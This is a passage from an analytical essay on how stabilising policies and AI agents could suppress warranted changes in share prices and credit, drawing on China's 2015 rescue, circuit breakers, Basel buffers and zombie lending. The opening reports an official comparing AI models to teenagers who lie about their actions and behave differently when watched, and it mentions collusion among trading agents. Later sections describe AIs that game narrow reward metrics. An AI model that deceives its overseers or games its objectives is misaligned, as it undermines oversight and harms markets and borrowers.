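Official warnings mostly concern the opposite danger. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all react to a shock at once and cause a "market meltdown" (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She also compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). The report adds that the Bank was studying herd behaviour with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The study includes possible emergency switches to limit or stop trading across a market, though Brunnermeier calls such switches "partly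 an illusion".

By November the Bank was more worried about controlling AI agents. Its *Financial Stability Report* says that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control them, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw a risk that deposits and investments could move faster, even if every agent did what its owner intended. But it also judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. The Bank is now testing AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a joint study called Project Logos.

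Barr made similar points in Milan on 16 November. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he warned of herding, self-learning algorithms that might manipulate markets, and agents that could speed up bank runs by moving customers' deposits. An agent that looks for better interest rates all day would detect signs of trouble at a bank long before most customers did.

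The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. Business Quarter reports that they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm could follow good practice in all four areas and still run a system that impedes warranted change, because a price that moves too little does not look like an incident.

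Officials come close to the problem of suppressed change when they discuss collusion. Barr mentioned collusion, and Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, did too. The simulated speculators that learned to trade cautiously made prices less informative, so collusion could delay warranted changes even in a calm market. Brunnermeier also expects that AI could make prices a poorer guide to what people know.

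### Too little movement, then too much

The same system can cause both dangers. As in the share-price model, a price that the system has held steady can jump when its support stops. Suppose bad news lowers a share's warranted price by 1 point a day, from 100 to 90 over ten days. Several AI systems buy enough to hold the price at 100 for nine days, and they appear to have removed its variation. On the tenth day they all reach their loss limits and stop buying, and the price drops by 10 points. Without them, investors would have seen ten falls of 1 point. If variation is the sum of squared daily moves, the systems have raised it from 10 to 100.

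Ordinary market makers would rarely behave like this, because they would lose money by paying 100 for a share worth 95. The example applies only to systems that have a stabilising goal or share a mistaken belief that the fall is temporary. Officials worry about a few models with overlapping data, which makes such a shared mistake more plausible.

The dangers could also come from different systems. Private AI may make crises faster, and authorities may respond with automatic support that makes prices less responsive. Today's warnings about volatility would then help create demand for over-damping. Borrowers who counted on the support could take on more debt, which would make the next crisis larger if the support failed.

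Regulators could look for both problems in the same market data. Too much damping would make prices adjust slowly, drifting in the same direction for days or weeks after important news. Amplification would make prices fall too far and then recover. If a growing share of each year's total price movement came on its few most volatile days, and prices adjusted more slowly to news on the other days, that would suggest both problems were present.

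## Stock market rescues, trading halts and the information in prices

Governments were trying to steady share prices long before anyone considered using AI to do it. They have bought shares, blocked new listings, banned bets on falling prices and halted all trading. Unlike most algorithms now used in markets, these authorities aimed to stabilise prices and had enough money or legal power to pursue that aim. Their record is still only an analogy for how an AI would behave.

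### Why a calmer price can be less informative

China's government intervenes in its stock market more often than Western governments do, and in booms as well as crashes. *China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out how this affects prices. The model has three kinds of trader. Noise traders represent the inexperienced small investors who do much of the trading in China. Professional investors trade against them, planning to sell one period later. The state also trades against them, to keep the price steady.

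Without state intervention, volatility can cause more volatility. If noise trading becomes more erratic, investors face a greater risk that the price will have fallen by the time they sell. So they demand a bigger discount before they buy from a panicking seller, which makes the price swing more and raises their risk again. Above a certain level of noise, they won't trade at all and the market breaks down. The state can help by taking on some of the risk, even if it knows no more about companies than anyone else.

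The state's own trading is imperfect, however. Suppose it offsets a fraction q of the noise traders' orders. Lobbying, officials' biases and poor information add errors to its trades, and these policy errors grow with q. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone can see what a company is worth, intervention multiplies the variance of the orders that disturb the price by

(1 − q)² + gq²,

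where g measures how erratic the state is. If g is 2, as in the paper's main numerical example, the best choice for q is a third, which cuts the variance by a third. Above two thirds, the state adds more noise than it removes.

In the full version of the model, nobody can see what a company will be worth, and each investor has time to study either the company's prospects or the state's next policy error. Investors choose whichever better predicts the price at which they will sell. They study the company if the state trades lightly, but if it trades heavily, its errors move the price so much that studying the state is more profitable.

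The market can settle into either of two equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns. In a fundamental-centric equilibrium, investors study companies, and their trades bring what they learn into the price. In a government-centric equilibrium, they all study the state, so nobody learns anything new about companies. In the paper's example, both patterns are possible when the intensity of intervention is between 0.22 and 0.40. Investors have more reason to study companies if they expect the next group to do the same, because the price at which they sell will then reflect companies' prospects.

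Prices are calmer in the government-centric equilibrium, even when the state intervenes no more intensively. An investor who buys because she has good news about a company looks to the state much like a noise trader, so the state sells against her and holds the price back. When all investors study the state instead, they know no more about the company than the state does. They make the same estimate of the noise and trade in the same direction as the state, which reduces price swings. But the price then strays further from the company's value, and can stray further than it would with no intervention. The simulated speculators also made prices less informative, but they did so by learning to trade cautiously on information they had, while these investors never gather that information.

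An AI rewarded only for low volatility would therefore prefer the government-centric equilibrium, and its score would improve as prices became less informative. Its operators would also need to measure how well prices reflect companies' prospects, which is much harder than measuring volatility.

Brunnermeier and colleagues weigh the interests of investors, noise traders, taxpayers and entrepreneurs who use share prices to decide how much to invest. They find that strong intervention is the best policy when noise trading is severe enough, or when entrepreneurs' results depend so much on the peculiarities of each project that share prices are a poor guide anyway. They argue that these conditions fit China, but that the country may stop needing strong intervention as investors gain experience and companies rely more on share prices. If the state then intervened less, volatility could jump even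 as prices became more informative.

In the paper, a government may also promise restraint so that investors will study companies, then intervene heavily once they have. Investors who foresee this will distrust the promise and study the government from the start. An AI that followed a fixed, published rule could keep such a promise more easily, and its trades would contain fewer errors for investors to predict. An AI that kept revising its strategy would lose much of that advantage.

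### China's share purchases in 2015

In *Government Stock Purchase Undermines Price Informativeness*, Dang, Li and Wang (2024) looked for signs of a government-centric equilibrium after the Chinese crash of 2015. Share prices had risen sharply that year as people borrowed to buy. In June the regulator banned brokers from arranging unregulated loans for this purpose, and prices began to fall. Many borrowers then had to sell shares to cover their debts, which drove prices down further. The market lost about 40% of its value in a month.

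From 6 July, a group of state-owned financial institutions known as the National Team bought shares directly. By the end of September, it held shares worth 1.6 trillion yuan in at least 1,401 companies, more than half of those listed.

Dang and colleagues compared 1,031 companies whose shares the National Team held at some point with 1,076 whose shares it never held, from two years before the crash to two years after. They measured how each company's shares changed when the state became an owner, after allowing for market-wide changes that month. They left out the 300 companies in the main share index because investors would have expected the state to buy those, though an earlier version that included them gave similar results. They also left out companies that listed after June 2015 and those on ChiNext, a market with easier listing requirements.

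The timing helped Dang and colleagues separate the effect of the state's share purchases from the effect of disclosing them. Everyone knew that the state was buying, but its full list of holdings did not become public until October, when companies published the names of their largest shareholders. In the first three months, state buying was associated with 5.65% lower volatility and no significant change in price informativeness. To measure the effect of disclosure, the researchers looked at shares that the latest report listed as state holdings but that the state was not currently trading. Disclosure was associated with a further 2.92% fall in volatility and a 13.1% fall in price informativeness.

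The 13.1% fall in informativeness is a small change in how shares move. Dang and colleagues measured informativeness by how much a share moves independently of the market and its industry, since news about one company should mostly move that company's shares. They used a logarithmic scale, on which a 13.1% fall for a share of average informativeness in the state-held group means that the market and industry explain about 44.1% of its movements instead of 43.2%. The estimate is also uncertain, because if disclosure had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time, or 6.5% of the time in a smaller sample of closely matched companies.

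The evidence that people did less research on these companies is stronger. After disclosure, an estimated 22% fewer analysts published reports on a state-held company, or 16% fewer in the matched sample. Companies on the Shenzhen exchange must publish records of site visits, which show that the number of visitors fell by 6–7%. These declines fit the model's prediction that investors would study companies less, but they do not show that investors studied the state instead.

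Prices also seem to have responded more slowly to company results. If a price reflects a profit report immediately, nobody can gain by trading on the report days later. Dang and colleagues calculated the return from buying shares after unexpectedly good results and selling them after unexpectedly bad ones. Over three trading days, this earned 0.75 percentage points more with state-held shares than with others. Before the intervention, it had earned about half a point less. They also report a larger gap of 1.51 points over 20 days, but that gap was almost as large before the state bought anything.

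If disclosure is harmful, a state could keep its holdings secret, but the public then couldn't check whether officials were favouring their friends, and insiders could profit from what they knew. The operators of an AI stabiliser would face a similar choice. Regulators need a record of its trades to tell whether its reference is out of date, but publishing its trades in each share may lead investors to study the system instead of companies. A reasonable compromise might be to give regulators the full record and publish only the totals.

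### What the rescue was worth, and to whom

Huang, Miao and Wang (2019), in *Saving China's Stock Market?*, estimate that the rescue raised the value of the rescued non-financial companies by 206 billion yuan, net of the cost of the purchases. They attribute the gain to extra demand for the shares, a lower risk of default, and easier trading. They also warn of long-run harms, including less informative prices and moral hazard, where people take more risks because they expect a rescue. Moral hazard is also a concern with rescue loans.

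The estimate depends heavily on the method. A draft of *Saving China's stock market* (Huang, Miao and Wang, 2016) had put the net benefit at between 5,697 and 6,635 billion yuan, about 30 times as much. Part of the gain is just the rise in share prices caused by the state's own buying. This helps existing shareholders but does not make the companies more productive, and anyone who buys at the supported price may lose money later. The lower risk of default is a more convincing benefit, because a sound company that survives a panic can keep its staff and finish its projects. The rescue may also have prevented a banking crisis, since banks had financed much of the borrowing used to buy shares.

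The 2015 purchases are poor evidence that stabilisers favour large incumbents. According to Dang and colleagues, the National Team began with leading companies but widened its purchases when the market kept falling. Apart from the largest fifth of companies, it spread its support almost evenly across sizes, and neither size nor state ownership significantly predicted which shares it bought. Companies with slower-growing sales were slightly more likely to receive support at first, which is at most weak evidence that it favoured older businesses.

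Other share purchases have been narrower. Dang and colleagues note that Japan's central bank built up about 19.3 trillion yen in funds that track share indexes, or 2.9% of the Tokyo market. Such purchases directly support only companies already in an index. China may also have bought index funds. In January 2024, $20.2 billion flowed into five large funds that track its main indexes, which analysts took as a sign of state buying, according to Radio Free Asia's *Can China's stock market support steps bring back the bull?*.

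Caixin's *China Deploys ‘National Team’ in Multi-Pronged Stock Market Rescue* (2026) reports that two state companies put about 60 billion yuan into shares and funds in July 2026 after another sharp fall. Part of the rescue favoured incumbents that the central government already controls. One of the two companies spent nearly 10 billion yuan on larger stakes in them, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ‘National Team’ Plows USD9 Billion Into Stocks to Steady Market*.

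### Companies waiting to list

The National Team bought shares only in companies that were already listed, while companies hoping to list had to wait. China's regulator often suspends new listings when the market is weak, which keeps new shares from competing with existing ones for investors' money. Brunnermeier and colleagues count nine suspensions from 1994 onwards, one lasting 15 months.

In *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, Cong and Howell (2021) studied companies that had approval to list when an indefinite suspension forced them to wait. Four years after approval, they were still applying for 18% fewer patents than companies that had avoided a suspension, according to *Government Interventions in Initial Public Offerings and Firm Innovation in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Cong and Howell estimate that the delayed companies needed 7.7 years to catch up.

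Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, but this is stronger evidence of harm to newcomers than anything in the record of the share purchases. Even if the regulator did not intend to favour incumbents, existing shareholders benefit from a smaller supply of new shares, while the companies waiting to list are harmed. An AI that controlled listings and was told to limit volatility could easily make the same choice, because a company that never lists adds nothing to market volatility.

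Cong and Howell conclude that uncertainty did more damage than a shortage of money, because managers took fewer risks and the delay disrupted research that builds up over years. This suggests that a suspension with a fixed end date should do less harm than one that lasts until officials think the market has recovered.

### Stopping people from selling

Authorities can also try to support prices by restricting sales. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. This lets people act on bad news about companies whose shares they don't own. In 2008 the US government temporarily banned short sales of financial companies' shares, and many other countries introduced their own bans.

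In a 2013 study, Beber and Pagano compared these short-selling bans across countries. Countries introduced and lifted them on different dates and applied them to different shares, so Beber and Pagano could separate the effects of the bans from those of the crisis. The bans made trading harder, especially in small companies. They also slowed the response of prices to news, especially in falling markets, which delayed warranted price changes. They failed to support prices as regulators wanted, except possibly those of US financial companies, which the government was also rescuing in other ways.

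China went further in July 2015, when it barred anyone who owned at least 5% of a company from selling shares in it. The ban shows that a measure can outlast its planned end date. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that it was meant to last six months, but the regulator extended it in January 2016 after the market fell sharply again.

### Limits on how far a price can move

A daily price limit delays a price change but doesn't prevent it. During the 2015 crash, a Chinese share could trade only within 10% of its previous closing price. Suppose bad news cuts what a share is worth from 100 to 60. The lowest permitted prices on successive days are 90, 81, 72.9, 65.6 and 59, so the price needs five days to reach 60. Until then hardly anyone will want to buy, so owners who need cash can't get it by selling.

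Under the limit, a share whose value doubles needs eight days to reach its new price, while one whose value rises by 2% can get there at once. Like the share-price damper, the limit applies the same rule to every company but holds back those whose prospects have changed most. It eventually lets the whole change through, unlike the damper, because the reference moves to the latest closing price each day.

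The US uses bands that follow prices much more closely. NYSE's *LULD Plan* (limit up–limit down) prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading pauses for five minutes. The stated purpose of the pauses is to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", so the designers recognised that a large move may be warranted.

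The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when a sell-off in Asia spread to the US and set off 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many companies' shares and trade like a share. Nearly half of the shares those funds held did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange when it opened, so traders couldn't easily work out what the funds were worth. Some halts came within a minute of trading starting or restarting, according to the fund industry's association, ICI.

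The bands also slowed the recovery, as The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports. Suppose panic selling takes a fund worth 100 down to 70, and 70 then becomes the reference price for a 10% band. Nobody can pay more than 77, even if they know the fund is worth 100.

Late openings and trading halts can't explain everything that happened that day. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply, even though all those shares opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

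### Halting the whole market

A circuit breaker stops trading across the market when a share index falls by a set amount. The US introduced one after the 1987 crash to give people time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. A 7% fall from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call circuit breakers the standard tool against runs in securities markets, which resemble bank runs, but say the tool remains poorly understood.

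China introduced its own stock market circuit breaker in January 2016, with a first threshold of 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a circuit breaker could cause the falls it is meant to contain. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell early as the index approaches the threshold that triggers one. Their sales push the index closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell. This is known as the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) had already shown in theory that traders might bring their trades forward in this way and make prices less stable.

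Chen and colleagues tested their model on trades in a popular US futures contract between 2013 and 2020. As the market moved closer to a circuit-breaker threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. It is hard to know how much of this the circuit breaker caused, because a market that has fallen almost 7% in a day would be under stress even without one.

Studies of the Chinese experiment disagree, partly because it lasted only four days. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices' response to information. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the first threshold and a second, higher one.

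Whether a circuit breaker does more good than harm also depends on why people are trading. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker can make people better off overall if irrational speculation drives most trades, but it can make them worse off if they trade mainly to share risk, as when an investor who can't afford a further loss sells to one who can.

Regulators cannot tell from a price fall alone which kind of trading caused it. In March 2020, the US circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends wider thresholds in countries where companies' prospects are more uncertain, and wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

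An AI could look for such evidence in thousands of shares at once, for example by checking whether buyers had suddenly disappeared or a fund was trading far below the value of its holdings. If it intervened only when it found these signs, it could let a large but orderly fall go ahead.

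## Credit policy: borrowing limits, capital buffers and loans to failing firms

Unlike share prices, lending has an official normal level, which bank regulators publish. The Basel Committee sets international banking standards, and after the 2008 crisis its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gave members a common formula for calculating that level.

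The formula guides the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold when lending has grown too much. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses first. To apply the formula, a regulator divides the total debt of households and non-financial companies by GDP, then subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. The result, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap.

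At a gap of 2 points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. At 10 points or more, it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a measure of a bank's loans and investments that counts the riskier ones more heavily. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

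The trend is the reference, and it comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter. If c is the credit ratio in each quarter t, the filter chooses the trend values μ that minimise

Σ (c_t − μ_t)² + λ Σ [(μ_{t+1} − μ_t) − (μ_t − μ_{t−1})]².

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The Basel rule sets λ at 400,000, compared with the 1,600 that economists normally use for business cycles, so the trend bends very slowly. The filter is also one-sided, so each quarter's trend uses only the data available by then.

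The committee mainly wants banks to enter a crisis with enough capital to keep lending. It describes slowing the boom, by making credit more expensive, as a "positive side benefit". Even a false alarm therefore does some good, because it leaves banks safer.

### When more lending is not excess

Suppose credit has stood at 100% of GDP for decades. Then a new register of payment records lets banks lend safely to people they used to refuse, and credit jumps to 112% of GDP and stays there. The table applies the Basel formula to this example.

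| Time since the jump | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100.7 | 11.3 | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 102.5 | 9.5 | 2.3% |
| 3 years | 106.7 | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 109.8 | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 113.7 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 14 years | 114.4 | −2.4 | 0 |

For about five years, the formula classifies wider access to credit as a danger. The trend then overshoots the new level, because the filter projects part of the earlier rise into the future. *Credit where credit is due*, from SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, cites simulations in which the effect of such a break takes 20 years to disappear fully.

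Real credit booms need not involve reckless lending. Baba, Dell'Erba and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Should Credit Gaps Be Measured?* that governments sometimes liberalise finance so that people can borrow more, and that many credit booms do not end in a crisis. They recommend looking at lending standards, house prices and borrowers' finances to tell good booms from bad ones.

The formula lets credit rise proportionally further above trend in countries where borrowing is still rare, because its thresholds are set in percentage points of GDP. If credit is 50% of GDP, it can rise 4% above trend before the buffer starts, compared with only 1% if credit is 200% of GDP.

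A past boom causes the opposite error. Suppose the ratio jumps from 100 to 130, stays there for ten years and then falls back to 100. Five years after the fall, the trend is still about 112, so the gap is −12. A new boom could add nearly 14 points of GDP to people's debts before the formula produced a buffer above zero.

Baba and colleagues found that in Spain, Denmark, Greece and Portugal, long after the bust, the formula still implied that lending should return to roughly its level at the peak of the boom. The Federal Reserve (2015) raised a related concern about the United States, where part of the upward trend before 2008 came from mortgage agencies that had taken on unsustainable debts. Policy based on a slow-moving reference can therefore restrict healthy growth in one decade and allow dangerous growth in the next.

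The gap can also widen when GDP falls, even if nobody borrows more. If credit is 144% of GDP and GDP falls by 4%, the ratio rises to 150%. If the gap was zero before the fall, the formula would give a buffer of about 1.25% in the middle of a recession, when firms most need loans. The Basel guidance warns regulators not to follow the formula in that case.

### How often the alarms hold up

*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) reconstructed the gap American regulators would have calculated each quarter from 1980 to 2010 and compared it with the gap calculated from the full data. It counted an alarm when the gap was in the top tenth of its values. With the Basel setting, only 40% of the real-time alarms also appeared in the full data, although the real-time gap caught 91% of the full-data alarms. The errors came mainly from the trend, which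 changed as later quarters were added, and hardly at all from corrections to the data.

They also estimated the effects of a false alarm at the end of 2001, as the US was coming out of a recession. A 2% buffer would have cut bank lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. The upper figure assumes that banks added a safety margin of their own, in which case lending would have shrunk over the following year instead of staying flat. Loan interest rates would have risen only slightly.

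Estimates made in hindsight can be wrong, because the full data include the lending boom that led to the 2008 crisis. That boom may have pulled the trend upwards and made the alarms of 2001 to 2003 look false. Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, argues that neither the early nor the late estimate can be treated as correct, because both keep changing. Across 43 countries, the first estimate of whether credit was above or below trend was later reversed 37% of the time. When the suggested buffer changed, the average change was 0.73% of risk-weighted assets, more than a quarter of the maximum.

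The formula's defenders judge it by whether it predicts crises. Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, compared the gap it produces with several alternatives in 42 economies with 34 banking crises between them. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the gap scored 0.76 a year before a crisis. This means that 76% of the time, it was larger in a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than in a randomly chosen quiet one. It scored between 0.69 and 0.76 at every horizon up to three years, and no alternative available in real time did significantly better.

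That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the trend is the right level of credit. Because crises are rare, most large gaps could still be false alarms. Drehmann and Yetman also left out the periods during and after crises, so their test provides little evidence about the long spells of negative gaps in Europe. They accept the main statistical criticisms of the filter and treat the gap only as an indicator.

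The prediction does not depend on the elaborate Basel trend either. In *Measuring the Credit Gap*, Hamilton and Leff (2020) showed that this trend is almost a straight line, and that simple growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio over five years predicts crises about as well. A regulator could use that growth as a warning without claiming to know how much people ought to borrow. In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2019) used data on 15 countries over nearly 150 years and found that a much more flexible trend gave the best warnings.

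However, better formulas bring only modest gains. *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020) compared formulas across 41 economies and found that the best alternative would have spared a regulator about one wrong decision in ten years.

### How regulators use the formula now

Regulators do not follow the formula mechanically. By July 2019, several European countries had set a buffer even though their gap was negative. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) tells regulators to calculate and disclose the gap, but says it need not dominate their decisions. An AI supervisor that applied the formula strictly would be less flexible than these regulators.

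Regulators can also depend less on the trend by using a "positive neutral" buffer. Banks hold some extra capital even when risks look ordinary, and regulators release it after a sudden shock. The Basel Committee (2024) reported that a growing number of countries had chosen this approach. It requires no fine judgement about whether a boom is healthy, but it makes some extra capital the new default.

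In July 2026 the ECB's Governing Council advised national authorities to generally keep their existing buffers, and said there was no sign that capital requirements were holding back credit. This is the kind of reason Bostrom and Ord's test calls for, since it explains why the present level is worth keeping. But total lending can look healthy while banks turn away a particular group, such as new firms without collateral.

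A stabiliser may need one signal for building up capital buffers and another for releasing them. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the credit-to-GDP gap worked best for building buffers up, but that credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) worked better for releasing them, because spreads react as soon as banks are in trouble.

### Misjudging what an economy can produce

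Central banks also rely on potential output, another reference that nobody can observe. It is what an economy can produce without pushing up inflation, and the output gap is the difference between actual and potential output. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), the economist Athanasios Orphanides calculated the interest rates that a standard rule would have recommended in the United States in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The recommendations differed considerably depending on whether he used the figures available at the time or later, revised ones.

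The rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, is

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap.

Suppose inflation is 6% and officials believe that output is 6% below potential. The rule gives a rate of 7%. If potential output has grown more slowly than they think, and output is only 1% below it, the correct rate is 9.5%. Officials who follow the rule perfectly will still set the rate 2.5 points too low.

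Orphanides later argued that a mistake of this kind helped cause the high inflation of the 1970s. Productivity growth had slowed permanently, but officials kept expecting the old trend and mistook the shortfall for a temporary slump, so they tried to restore a level of output the economy could no longer sustain. Other economists put more blame on central bankers for responding too weakly to inflation itself, so the misjudged trend is probably only part of the explanation.

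### Who loses access to a mortgage

A borrowing limit acts more directly than a capital buffer. It caps the size of a mortgage relative to the borrower's income or the price of the home. The limit is the same for everyone, but it mainly restricts people with low incomes or small savings.

Suppose a home costs €300,000 and a new rule raises the minimum deposit from 10% to 20%. A first-time buyer who needed €30,000 now needs €60,000. Even if the rule lowers house prices by 5%, the deposit is €57,000. A family that already owns a home can use the money from selling it for the deposit, so the rule gives existing owners an advantage over newcomers.

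In 2015, Ireland limited the size of mortgages relative to both the borrower's income and the property's value. *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Acharya, Bergant and colleagues, 2022) uses records of individual loans to trace the effects. Mortgage credit moved from low-income to high-income borrowers and from cities to rural counties. House prices then rose more slowly in the most overheated areas, which helped people who could still buy there. The banks most affected by the limits took more risk elsewhere by buying securities and lending to companies.

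The Irish central bank tried to reduce the harm to newcomers by setting looser limits for first-time buyers. From 2023 it let them borrow four times their income, up from three and a half. Such an exception widens access but gives up some protection against a boom, and people have to decide how much of each they want.

In Britain from 2014, loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income could make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. *Macroprudential Policy, Mortgage Cycles, and Distributional Effects* (Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues, 2024) compared lenders near the limit with lenders well below it, and followed the effects into a downturn. Lenders near the limit made fewer of these loans, especially to people on low incomes. Other lenders replaced many of the lost loans, but not those to low-income borrowers.

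House prices rose more slowly in the areas that the British rule affected most. When the housing market weakened after the 2016 Brexit referendum, prices held up better there and fewer low-income borrowers defaulted. The rule therefore protected some poorer households but kept others from getting a mortgage. Those others gained nothing from the lower default rate and may have spent those years paying rent.

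The benefits can also be small. *Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) studies an American rule that exposed lenders to more legal risk if a borrower's debt payments exceeded 43% of income. The rule eliminated 15% of the affected loans and led 20% of the remaining borrowers to take on less debt. But the paper estimates that the rule would have reduced defaults only slightly in the 2008 housing crisis. Limiting debt relative to income does not prevent people from losing their jobs or house prices from collapsing.

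These studies measure lost loans much more precisely than avoided crises, because loans are plentiful and crises are rare. An AI that learned from them might therefore underrate the benefits of avoiding crises. An AI rewarded only for fewer defaults would make the opposite mistake, because it would score best by refusing everyone with a low or unpredictable income.

### Whether bank rules favour large lenders

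Bank rules can also protect incumbents by costing small lenders more. Since 2007, many large banks have used their own statistical models to calculate their capital requirements, while most small ones have used a standard table. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined German loans and found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, which lowered their capital requirements and benefited large banks at the expense of smaller ones.

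The countercyclical buffer seems less likely to favour large lenders. It applies at the same rate to every bank that lends in a country, and regulators set further buffers for the largest banks. In American data for 2001 and 2003, Edge and Meisenzahl found that large banks held only slightly more capital than they needed to count as well capitalised. A new buffer would therefore have constrained a small number of large banks, while most small banks already had enough capital. Whether a rule favours large lenders depends on its design, and complicated rules that reward expensive modelling are more worrying.

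### Loans that keep failing firms alive

Japan is the clearest case of credit policy protecting incumbents. After share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many companies could not repay their loans. Their banks often gave them new loans or lower interest rates instead of cutting them off.

A bank with little capital has a strong reason to keep lending to a failing company. Suppose a company owes the bank €10 million, of which the bank would recover €4 million in a bankruptcy. If the bank calls in the loan, it must report a loss of €6 million, which might push its capital below the legal minimum. If it lends the company enough to pay the interest, it reports no loss this year. Japanese regulators mostly tolerated the practice, since a wave of bankruptcies would have endangered the banks as well.

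In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) called companies zombies if they paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would normally pay. Zombies made up 5% to 15% of the listed firms in the study until 1993, and more than 25% in every year after 1994.

The harm spread to healthy companies. A failing builder with subsidised loans can bid for contracts below cost, which lowers the prices its rivals can charge. It also keeps workers and land that a better builder could use, which raises the wages rivals must pay. The resulting thin profits may deter entrepreneurs from starting firms. Caballero and colleagues found that industries with more zombies created fewer jobs, and that healthy companies in them invested less and hired fewer people. The more productive companies did not gain market share as they normally would.

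Europe had a similar experience after 2012, when the European Central Bank promised to buy the bonds of troubled governments if necessary. The promise raised bond prices, which strengthened the banks that held them. In *Whatever It Takes*, Acharya, Eisert and colleagues (2019) found that banks that were still weak afterwards lent at very low interest rates to struggling companies they already knew. Those companies mostly kept the money as cash rather than investing or hiring more, and sound companies in the same industries suffered. In *Zombie Credit and (Dis-)Inflation*, Acharya and other colleagues found that fewer firms entered or left the European industries where this lending increased, which is direct evidence of harm to newcomers.

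The harm done by the loans themselves is hard to measure, because an industry in trouble will have both more failing firms and weaker healthy ones even if no bank subsidises anybody. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini examined nearly all links between banks and firms in Italy from 2008 to 2013 in *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis*. Weak banks were less likely to cut off credit to failing firms, and more healthy firms went out of business as a result. But the effect on the growth of the healthy firms that survived was negligible. The Japanese and Italian studies found similar behaviour by weak banks but different amounts of harm to other firms.

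The pandemic raised the same worry on a larger scale, because governments supported millions of firms with loans, grants and guarantees. The case for support was stronger this time, since even a well-run restaurant could be closed by law in 2020. In *COVID-19 and SME Failures*, Gourinchas, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2020) estimated for 17 countries that the failure rate of small and medium-sized firms would have risen by nearly 9 percentage points without support. They estimated that supporting only viable firms in danger of failing would have cost about 0.5% of GDP, compared with 1.8% for equally effective support for all firms.

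Early evidence did not show that this support had stopped the normal process in which weaker firms fail and new ones enter. Far fewer French firms than usual failed in 2020, but *Will Schumpeter Catch Covid-19?* (Cros, Epaulard and Martin, 2021) found that low productivity and high debt still predicted which ones did. In the United States, new business applications rose to record levels, so newcomers were not generally shut out. Support lasting a decade, as in Japan, might have had a different result.

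An AI managing loans for a weak bank would keep lending to failing firms, as the Japanese banks did, if its goal was to keep reported losses steady. A government's AI told to limit bankruptcies would do the same. The figures show bankruptcies immediately but don't include firms that nobody starts.

### Whether recessions clear the way for better firms

It might seem to follow that authorities should let recessions run their course. On this view, a downturn closes the least productive firms and frees their workers for better ones. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016) tested the idea with American census data in *Reallocation in the Great Recession: Cleansing or Not?*

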